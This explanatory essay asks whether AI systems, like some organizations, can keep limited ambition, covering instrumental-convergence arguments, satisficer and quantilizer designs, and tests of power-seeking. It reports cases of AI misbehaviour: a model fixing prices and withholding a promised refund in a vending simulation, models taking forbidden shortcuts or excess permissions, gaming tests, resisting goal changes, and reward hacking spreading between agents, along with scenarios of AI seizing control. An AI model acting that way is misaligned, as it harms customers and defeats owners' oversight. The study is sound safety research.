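In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese investor SoftBank then agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but could cut its own contribution if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

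OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had examined the plan. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint the company's board.

An example with invented numbers shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose investors' caps added up to $200 billion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $800 billion under the old rules, but its new 26 percent share would be only $260 billion. If the company paid out just $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and would now get $52 billion. The nonprofit does better under the new arrangement unless payouts exceed about $270 billion. The example leaves out the foundation's right to more shares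 if the company's value rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The old cap would have mattered most if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which is also when investors had the most to gain from removing it.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, finished training the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it then. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it hadn't wanted to speed up progress in AI, and that it released Claude once the gap between Claude and the public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

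In September 2023 Anthropic committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put matching safety measures in place. A later version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and promised instead to publish regular reports on risk and plans for reducing it. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone while competitors raced ahead.

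A third company, Safe Superintelligence, has limited what it sells. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in 2024 and planned to release nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. It still had no product in late 2025, though Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change. The company didn't limit its resources in the same way, and had raised about $3 billion.

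Both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to rivals when they changed their rules. That fits the view that competition erodes restraint, but companies' explanations are weak evidence of their motives. Competition is a convenient reason for people who want to expand anyway, and many of the decision-makers owned shares or worked for companies that needed investors. Still, OpenAI's need for money was real, because SoftBank had attached a condition to its funding. Three companies over seven years are also too few to show that such limits always fail.

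### Which limits last

Famous survivors are a poor guide to what makes restraint last. Burlingham looked for admirable companies that had stayed small, so his search excluded those that stayed small and failed. Suppose 5,000 firms limit their growth and 5,000 grow modestly, with the Dutch table's yearly risks of 7 and 6 percent respectively. After 50 years, about 133 restrained firms and 227 growing ones are left. The owners of the 133 could credit restraint for their success, although it had slightly reduced their chances of surviving each year.

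Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traced its history to the year 578, is perhaps the most famous survivor. It borrowed to invest in property in the 1980s, and its debts led it to become part of a larger construction company in 2006. Its history alone can't show that it lasted 1,400 years because it kept to temples, or that it failed because it stopped. Most of the small builders that also kept to one trade have disappeared, and no one recorded why.

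The cases that ended badly are at least as informative as the survivors. Building society members could vote for a conversion that paid them, and OpenAI's investors could withhold money until the company removed its profit cap. In both cases, the people with power over the limit stood to gain by removing it. The monks of Westvleteren also control their own limit, but brewing more beer would bring them money they don't want and disturbance they have tried to avoid. Legal rules can help by making a limit slow or expensive to change, but the people in charge can change even a charter if they want to, as Carlsberg's foundation did.

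An organization is also more likely to keep its limit on growth if it can fund itself. A plumber whose income covers her costs doesn't have to persuade an investor that staying small is a good idea. A developer of advanced AI needs billions of dollars before it knows what it will earn, and the amount rises as its rivals spend more.

A limit is also more likely to last if the reason for it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's reason for pausing was to make the world safer, but the company came to believe that pausing wouldn't do that if its rivals kept going. An owner who enjoys running a small shop has no such reason to reconsider, so she is more likely to keep it small until she retires.

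## Whether the record of organizations carries over to AI

The record of organizations that chose not to expand may be weak evidence about AI, because an AI system running a small shop wouldn't retire, might not share its owner's preference for staying small, and could copy itself to run a thousand more shops. But the main argument for expecting AI systems to expand doesn't depend on anything specific to computers. If it holds for AI, it should also hold for companies, and many companies have stayed small.

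### The argument for expansion

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Later, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated it with a chess robot that wants only to win as many games as possible against good players. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The robot can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries.
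2. It would win more often with faster computers, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both.
3. It can use resources for longer if it gets them early, and an early start keeps them from others, so it has a reason to hurry.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against theft or violence, so it will use them if they work.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. He therefore recommends both giving AI systems cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws.

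In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also argued that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both claims are right, we may be able to predict that a very capable AI will seek resources without knowing its final goal.

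*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would probably have a huge number of preferences, some of them open-ended. It would then differ from a robot that wanted only ten wins, which could presumably stop after ten. One open-ended preference is enough to keep an AI expanding, because an AI that has fully achieved 999 of its thousand goals can still use every spare computer to pursue the last. Having several goals restrains the monks of Westvleteren only because a bigger brewery would disturb the quiet they also want.

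### Grace's objections

Grace tested the argument by rewriting it with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Companies pursue goals, those goals differ from the public's, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right ones. A large company can also do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, companies should be about to take control of the future from everyone else. Few people expect that, though companies do cause real problems. Grace accepts that companies may be safer because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. But then people making the argument need to name those differences and show that they matter.

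Another objection is that taking over the universe is so difficult that it would be a ridiculous plan for nearly every human goal, even though it would help with almost any goal if it were easy. Grace says this even includes finding romance. An AI told to increase Amazon's market share might also do better by selling more things than by fighting humanity. Deadlines matter too. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't leave the board to raise money. Omohundro's robot has a reason to gather resources partly because its goal has no deadline.

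How much the risk of trying to seize control matters depends on whether the AI's goal has a limit. Suppose an AI can get 90 percent of what it wants through ordinary business, while trying to seize control would give it everything if it worked and nothing if it failed. Trying makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. But if the goal is open-ended, and control would achieve 100 times as much as business would, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. Grace's objection is therefore strong for an AI with a limited goal and much weaker for one with an open-ended goal.

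Grace also doubts that useful AI systems have to be maximizers. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for new ways to make the house tidier. An AI could behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, with ordinary business plans and no interest in controlling the world. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, so they may want the same from AI.

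Buyers don't always ask for that, though. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had run a simulated vending-machine business under instructions to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model organized price-fixing with its rivals, and it promised a customer a refund, then deliberately withheld it. The instructions encouraged this behavior, and the model seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. Still, it searched for profitable tricks, which Grace's reflex-driven robot would not do.

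### What rationality alone implies

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) asks how much of Bostrom's list we could predict from rationality alone. Gallow, a philosopher, first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the effort and risk of failure aren't worth it to him. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that arguments about catastrophe need an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

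Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely random. He finds that for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, but he does find weaker tendencies to favor actions with more predictable results, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later.

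Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and she knows in advance what they are but can keep only one. She takes the first only if she likes it best, so there is a 90 percent chance that she waits. Waiting looks a little like gathering power, but it differs from wanting to stay alive. Gallow describes a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if Sia survives, brings her back to the same choice. Other things being equal, she leans toward playing, because playing can lead to more choices.

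A reader of Gallow's draft objected that comparing whole plans hides what matters, because even if any two plans are equally attractive on average, most of the best plans may begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology. Gallow replied that there are more plans of this kind, but that they also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger.

Most agents can have a reason to gather resources first and still gain little by it, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent will choose one of 100 projects, but its current resources put only ten of them within reach. Its favorite is equally likely to be any of the 100, so if agents lose nothing by gathering resources first, 90 percent of them will do so. If the value of each project is a random number from 0 to 1, the best of ten averages 0.91 and the best of 100 averages 0.99. An agent that would lose more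 than about 0.08 by waiting should therefore, on average, start work at once. Agents would gain far more from gathering resources if a few projects were worth vastly more than the rest.

Tarsney shows that agents can also disagree about which position is more powerful. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent, with the others equally likely. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 92 percent chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. An organization that already has enough resembles the first agent, so it has more use for protection than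 for expansion.

Even the tendency to preserve one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that rationality doesn't require it. The dispute matters for bounded ambition because, if capable agents do protect their goals, an AI that wants only a limited amount should resist anyone who tries to make it want more. Few organizations can do this once their founders leave.

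We can't predict whether an AI will expand just from knowing that it is rational. We also need to know its goals, what drawbacks expansion would have, and who would oppose it. Organizations have faced such drawbacks and opposition, so their record is relevant to AI, but only if AI systems would face them too.

### Why companies may be a poor comparison

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think the record of organizations eventually won't carry over to AI systems. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) They argue that a company contains only a small part of humanity, its staff only partly share its aims, and it wastes much of their effort through poor coordination. It has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. AI developers, by contrast, will keep building more capable systems, so seizing control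 will keep getting easier for AI.

Jenner and Treutlein also doubt that we can avoid the danger by building AI that doesn't maximize. If we want an AI to do something nobody knows how to do, such as preventing all diseases, it has to find new methods, and many of those will involve acquiring resources. Competition makes tasks harder as well. An AI that places election advertisements well enough to win may be harmless until the other party has one too, because it then has to beat another powerful AI.

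Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote on Twitter that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, we would have to give those corporations the right values too. An online chess match in 1999 gives some support to his first claim. More than 50,000 people voted on moves against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with advice from several strong young players. They lost after 62 moves. But Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the crowd played much better than most of its members would have alone.

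Groups of people are more successful when they can divide up the work. Grace mentions that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and no genius could have done it alone. The record of organizations is therefore useful evidence about AI systems that can do far more work than a person, but weaker evidence about those that can think of things no group of people would.

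Jenner and Treutlein's reply also treats the rest of the world as fixed. A reader objected that a soldier with modern weapons could defeat a great many ancient soldiers, but no soldier today can seize even a small city, because others have modern weapons too. Capable AI systems might likewise keep one another in check, depending on whether they would side with each other against people. A slower danger is that people could still legally own the economy but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it.

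### Restraint and containment

Some critics think Grace picked the wrong organizations. The most powerful ones are governments, which have seized territory, killed millions of people and built enough nuclear weapons to cause a global disaster. If we judged by governments, we would be less confident that capable goal-directed systems are safe. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever.

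Companies might also behave more like governments if nobody stopped them. By the early 19th century the East India Company, a British trading firm, had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company and ended its trading monopolies. In 1858, after a large rebellion in India, the British state took over the company's territory. No modern company has an army like that, but voluntary restraint by boards of directors can hardly explain why.

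The record of organizations therefore shows both restraint and *containment*. The abbey at Westvleteren and the Ontario repair shop show restraint, since they could have grown and chose not to. Large companies often show containment, because they seek power but courts, rivals, voters and armies limit how much they get. In the cheap-growth test, a contained company is like Wells Fargo under its asset cap, staying the same size until the limit is removed.

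Grace's comparison still holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Companies show that the world can live with powerful systems that try to expand, as long as something stronger constrains them, but not that such systems will stop by themselves. So it matters which of the forces that held organizations back would also hold back AI.

### Copying managers

Penrose thought firms can't grow quickly because new managers take time to train. AI could remove much of that obstacle. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that the great advantage of AI workers is that firms can copy them, along with what they have learned. A firm might need a year to go from ten human managers to twelve, but it could make a thousand copies of one good AI manager in an afternoon if it could pay for the computing.

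Copying AI managers would also weaken one of the reasons Penrose gave for why firms grow. She thought experienced managers with time to spare push a firm to find them new projects. A firm that rents computing can switch off the AI managers it doesn't need. The pressure would remain for companies that own data centers, since an idle data center costs nearly as much to own as a busy one.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the limit is loosening quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading research isn't the same as running a company.

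The effect on growth depends on how long supervision takes. Suppose supervising a project takes a person a fifth as long as leading one.

| Share of work that AI leads | Work the same staff can handle | If supervision took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times as much | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.26 times | 1.35 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 5 times | No limit from staff time |

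At 26 percent, the limit has barely moved. It loosens much faster as AI takes over the remaining work, but it remains as long as people supervise every project. Penrose's shortage would then be a shortage of supervisors. A company could escape it by supervising less, and might be tempted to if it had aggressive rivals.

Data on firm size are mixed so far. Carta, which keeps share records for American start-ups, reported that solo founders started about 36 percent of new companies in the first half of 2025, up from 24 percent in 2019. AI may help people manage without partners, but part of the rise came before AI assistants were useful. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* that American companies that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster in both sales and employment, especially if they were already large. So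 AI may help small firms get by with fewer people and help large ones grow.

AI might make experienced people scarcer for a while. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI later employed fewer junior staff than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer. Junior staff become the next managers, so if AI proves a poor substitute for senior managers, firms that cut junior hiring could reach Penrose's limit sooner.

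### How well AI agents work together

A thousand copied managers are useful only if they can cooperate. Williamson thought that large firms lose control because orders change as they pass down the layers. AI agents have an advantage because they can pass on a message word for word and can all read the original instructions. In the earlier example of Williamson's model, the most profitable firm would have 25 workers if 80 percent of the leader's intentions survived each layer, and more than a billion if 95 percent did. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI agents communicate slightly better or slightly worse than people.

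How well teams of AI agents did in 2025 depended heavily on the task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a lead agent with several assistants did about 90 percent better than a single agent on an internal test of research questions. The team also used roughly four times as much computing, so the task had to be valuable enough to justify it. Searching for information suits a team because the assistants can work separately.

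*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 180 arrangements. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, teams with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Mistakes multiplied most when no one checked the agents' work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) found agents withholding information that others needed, ignoring one another's advice and finishing without checking the result, all of which are familiar problems in large offices.

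Newer models are much more capable, and some of these weaknesses have probably shrunk. Others may arise because the AIs are copies of one another. Suppose three managers review each decision, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the firm gets only about 3 percent of its decisions wrong. If all three are copies that make the same mistakes, it gets 10 percent wrong, the same as a single manager would.

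Something like this may have happened in Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its offices. The first version gave too many discounts, so in late 2025 the company added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests to be generous to customers in other ways about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the second may well have shared the first's tendency to please people.

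Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This differs from the loss of control Williamson described, in which orders gradually weaken as they pass from layer to layer, because here a different aim replaces the original one and then spreads.

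Losing control of agents in this way may not reliably limit growth. A firm whose agents cheat may be less profitable and so have less reason to grow. But if the agents learn from one another to take resources they shouldn't, the group could expand even though its owners want it to stay small.

### Owners' tastes

Some owners keep their firms small because they dislike managing people. If an inexpensive AI took over the managing, the owner who stopped at seven employees would expand to ten, the most profitable size. She stayed small in the cheap-growth test because she would still have had to manage a larger staff, but AI could remove that burden too.

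Other reasons for staying small are harder to remove through automation. The monks of Westvleteren want quiet, and the Ontario repair shop wants its staff to know its customers. Even a perfect AI manager wouldn't change either wish. Owners like these could use AI to work fewer hours, just as the monks used double brews.

An AI system won't have the tastes that lead some owners to keep their firms small unless its training happens to produce them. But it could follow an owner's instructions more faithfully than her heirs would, since it needn't retire or grow ambitious. Developers replace their models often, though, and the next model may interpret the same instructions differently. An AI-run firm might go through such a change every few months, compared with every 30 years for a family firm passing from one generation to the next.

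### Staff who can refuse or leave

An organization can't do much that its staff refuse to do. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on software for analyzing military drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. A firm staffed by AI would be less constrained by such protests because, although AI models refuse some requests, the company that controls a model can usually retrain it or switch to another.

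But employees don't always hold an organization back. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees were about to sell shares in the company. Replacing people with AI would remove both the staff who want growth and those who object to it.

Uncertainty about who will cooperate also restrains people. An officer who wants to stage a coup has to trust the other plotters, and many coups fail for lack of that trust. Copies of one AI might find trust easier, since each could expect the others to think as it does. Omohundro suggests that this trust would have limits, because a system is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's, even a copy's. How far copies would trust each other is an open and probably very important question.

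### Money and law

AI systems still need money to pay for computing. An AI-run bakery would still have a most profitable size, because copying its manager wouldn't create more demand for bread. Grace points out that AI systems generally don't receive wages or own property, so what they earn goes to their owners. An AI that wanted to expand for its own purposes would have to persuade its owners, deceive them or steal from them. For the company that owns the AI, however, finance can encourage expansion. Investors pressed OpenAI to remove the cap on their profits, and other developers also depend on investors who expect growth.

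Competition for chips could add to this pressure. Factories can't quickly make more of the most advanced chips, so for a while companies are bidding for a nearly fixed supply, as shops do for sites in a city center. A developer that keeps its spending constant while its rivals spend more will end up with less computing power than before.

Laws that restrict a company's assets or business would also apply to an AI-run company, but laws that count employees might not. A French firm with 49 employees and 10,000 AI agents would still be below the threshold for a works council. The law also controls organizations by threatening the people inside them with fines or prison. Omohundro suggests that AI systems might accept law-abiding goals to avoid a worse punishment, as some criminals agree to rehabilitation. This is a form of containment, and it works only while the state is strong enough to punish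 the system.

### Which restraints carry over

The table assumes that people still own AI systems and can switch them off. If people lost that control, money and law would offer much less protection, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on the systems' goals.

| Restraint on organizations | Does it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limited demand for a product | Carries over | Copying managers doesn't create customers |
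| Finance | Carries over for AI systems, weakly for their developers | Computing costs money and owners keep the earnings, but investors often want growth |
| Laws on assets or types of business | Carry over | They bind the company, whoever does the work |
| Laws that count employees | Weaken | AI agents aren't employees |
| Scarce trained managers | Weakens | Firms can copy AI managers, though human supervisors remain scarce |
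| Owners' dislike of managing people | Weakens | AI can do the managing |
| Owners' wish for a small organization | Carries over while those owners stay in charge | Better managers don't change what the owners want |
| Staff who refuse or leave | Weakens | Companies can retrain or replace a model that refuses |
| Control lost between layers | Unknown | Agents can share exact instructions, but also mistakes and bad habits |
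| Difficulty of conspiring | Unknown | Copies may trust one another more than people do |
| Stronger or equal rivals | Unknown | It depends on whether one system, or a group of them, can outgrow the rest |

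## Whether limited ambition can be built into AI and survive competition

An AI system won't value quiet by default as the Westvleteren monks do, so researchers have looked for ways to build in a limit on its ambition. Giving it a limited target isn't enough, because it may take extreme measures to reach that target. A design that works must also compete with AI systems that have no such limit.

### Why "good enough" allows extreme plans

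Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer, and all the offers are harmless, but a capable AI can also choose harmful plans. In a standard toy example from AI safety, an AI's owner wants at least nine paperclips. The AI could bend some wire or take over a steel company. Both plans are good enough, so satisficing gives it no reason to prefer the wire. A lazy AI would probably choose the wire, but its restraint would come from laziness, not from satisficing, as it does in managers who want a quiet life.

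The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong went further in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, arguing that a satisficer can meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer should achieve at least as much of the goal. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, this may be the easiest way.

One of Armstrong's readers gave the example of Sally, who goes on a game show and wants a strategy that wins her at least nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins it, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so she expects an average of only 8.5. If she makes herself a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for ten and average the nine she wants.

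Sally could instead decide in advance to refuse the nine, but then she would already be behaving like a maximizer. The example also depends on a target that is only just within reach. If 8.5 had been enough for Sally, she would have had no reason to change.

Giving an AI several goals may help. Another reader suggested that if an AI needed enough of hundreds of different things, few extreme plans would deliver them all. Armstrong replied that such an AI is still a satisficer with a single combined target, which it meets when its worst-served goal reaches its threshold. That is true, but fewer plans would meet the combined target than would meet any one threshold. This protects only what the goals cover, so an AI with thresholds for income and quiet could still cheat its customers.

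### Why a capped goal can still reward more resources

An AI whose goal is to make at least nine paperclips on average might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion, since that averages ten. Designers can make such gambles unattractive by giving the AI no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. But an AI with a capped goal still has a reason to make sure it reaches the cap.

Suppose an AI scores 1 if a report reaches its owner by Friday and 0 if it doesn't. It has a 99.9 percent chance of success. It could raise that to 99.99 percent by taking over spare servers in case its own fail. If it loses nothing by taking them, it will do so, and then look for more to reach 99.999 percent. Some of the managers in Gormley and Matsa's study similarly bought other companies to reduce risk.

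But the AI gains very little from the servers. If taking them carries even a 1 in 1,000 risk that someone will notice and switch the AI off, its chance of success falls to about 99.89 percent, and it does better by leaving them alone. An AI with an open-ended goal might accept a far greater risk. A capped goal makes an AI easy to deter, but only while people can catch it. This AI would expand in the cheap-growth test.

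Designers could also penalize the AI for the resources it uses. If each extra server lowered its score by 0.001 points, the AI would not add one to gain 0.0009. The penalty would have to cover every kind of resource, including those that other systems gather for the AI. Another of Armstrong's readers warned that a satisficer might build a maximizing helper, which might keep going after the satisficer had stopped.

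### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposed a design called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works as follows:

1. Start with the actions that a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is.
2. Rank them by how well they serve the goal.
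3. Keep only the best fraction, q, such as the top 1 percent.
4. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to how likely a person would be to take it.

Suppose a manager is equally likely to pick any of 10,000 plans for making money on the stock market. One would make the most money but crash the market. The manager would pick it 1 time in 10,000. A maximizer that ignored the crash would pick it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random among the best 100 plans, so it would pick the disastrous one 1 time in 100.

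This is the worst case, because the disastrous plan ranks among the best. If it ranked lower, the quantilizer would never choose it. In general, keeping only the top fraction q of actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI imitated people, a limit that satisficing does not guarantee.

The guarantee weakens when the AI makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, and a person would take each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and therefore both with a chance of 1 in a million. A quantilizer that chooses separately at each step could take each with a chance of up to 1 in 10, and therefore both with a chance of up to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the person's risk. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

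A quantilizer is also only as safe as the behavior it imitates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where we would get a heap we can trust. *When to use quantilization* adds that ordinary actions can have enormous, unpredictable long-term effects. If ordinary behavior already carries a serious risk of catastrophe, a quantilizer that could multiply that risk by 100 is not safe.

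MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a maximizer if people would find that bizarre. The assumption that they would was safer in 2015 than it is now, when companies routinely give work to AI agents.

Ordinary behavior also includes a lot of expansion. About 24 percent of the new American business owners that Hurst and Pugsley studied wanted their firm to be as large as possible. A quantilizer that imitated those owners and ranked their plans by expected profit would probably choose one of the more ambitious plans. It might well open a hundred shops, though it would be unlikely to commit a crime like bank robbery. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends formal results about power-seeking from maximizers to other decision-makers, including quantilizers.

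Owners may not want to give up profit for this kind of safety. If the best of the 10,000 plans earns $1 billion honestly and the next 99 earn $1 million each, the quantilizer earns about $11 million on average. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers would lose too much performance to be worth using. The loss would be much smaller in a job where the hundredth-best plan is nearly as good as the best.

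### Aiming for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Jobst Heitzig and his co-authors instead describe an AI that must keep the expected total of whatever it is measured on within a target range. It chooses among the actions that do this by other criteria, such as safety.

For example, a delivery AI might aim for an average of 95 to 100 parcels a day. If one plan delivers 80 and another 120, it can choose between them by tossing a coin, which gives an average of 100. An average of 1,000 would miss the target, so the AI can't succeed by building a maximizer. Because only the average has to fall within the range, the AI also has no reason to gather spare vans just to make success more certain.

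An aspiration-based AI can also have a separate target range for each of several measures instead of combining them into one score, much as the monks need both income and quiet. But these ranges alone don't prevent extreme plans. An AI could meet a target average of 100 parcels by taking an even chance of delivering 200 or none, or by closing the road to everyone else and delivering exactly 100. The safety criteria have to exclude such plans, and designers still need to work out what those criteria should be.

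### Making extra resources worth less

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, whatever their final goals turn out to be. They recommend a scoring rule of this form, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

With this rule, $100 scores 0.63, $394 scores 0.981, and the entire universe scores 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion against people has a 50 percent chance of giving it everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. If people offer it $394 to cooperate and it thinks there is a 51 percent chance they will pay, cooperating is worth slightly more than 0.5. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough.

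Paying an AI not to rebel works only while it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If it is 95 percent sure that a rebellion would succeed and 90 percent sure of payment, no offer is large enough. Too much risk aversion can also make an AI a poor employee, though not a threat to the world, because it might rather steal $10 with near certainty than accept an uncertain $394.

Thornley and MacAskill's AI does not have bounded ambition in the full sense, because it always prefers more resources to fewer. It stays small when growth is risky but would expand if growth became safe. They would prefer an AI that doesn't care about acquiring resources at all, but think it may be extremely difficult to train, since most training tasks reward an AI for getting what it needs.

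Developers can apparently train some risk aversion into a model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the risk aversion carried over to situations unlike those in training, though the models had only 9 to 31 billion parameters. Thornley and MacAskill say that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Nobody can safely test whether this trait would hold if an AI had a real chance to seize power.

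Leading models already show a little of this caution. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of a small gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and about 15 percent when the stakes reached $10 million. Two open models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. An AI that followed Thornley and MacAskill's formula would be far more cautious than any of these models, taking $70 for certain over a 50 percent chance of $10 million.

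### What current models do with spare access

These designs are mostly theoretical, and today's leading models are not pure maximizers, satisficers or quantilizers. Researchers can still test whether the models take more than they need.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave seven leading models routine jobs on a Linux computer. For example, a model asked to create an account that could only read log files would count as seeking power if it also gave itself unlimited access. In some runs, the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests. Across 2,800 tasks, after correcting for errors by the AI judges, the researchers estimated that models sought power between 0 and about 5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to their goals were bigger problems.

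*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether ten models would take forbidden shortcuts. In one task, a cloud service was running out of money, and the model could request more or take credits from another team without approval. The models took forbidden shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, which implies a rate of about 17 percent for those two and about 2 percent for the other eight. An owner's choice of model therefore matters a great deal.

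Blocking the permitted route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like satisficing than an open-ended desire for resources. Most models looked for extra resources mainly when they couldn't finish the job without them, like the bakery owner who considers a second shop only when profit falls short. An AI may therefore seek more resources if its owner sets impossible targets than if its owner sets easy ones.

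#### Tasks where enough is better than more

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models over long periods on tasks with a natural limit. Some tasks resembled keeping body temperature steady, where too much is as bad as too little. Others required balancing several goals or had diminishing returns. The models often seemed to understand the limits at first, but then began increasing one quantity indefinitely and usually didn't recover.

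This failure differs from seizing another team's budget, because the models had no use for the excess. It also suggests that short tests can miss a loss of restraint that appears only after many steps. Newer models may do better, but an AI that runs a business for years will take far more steps than any of these tests included.

#### Simulated businesses

A simulated business seems like a natural place to look for limited ambition. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI runs a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a later version lasts a simulated year, and in another, several AI agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* itself extends the idea to different operating scales.

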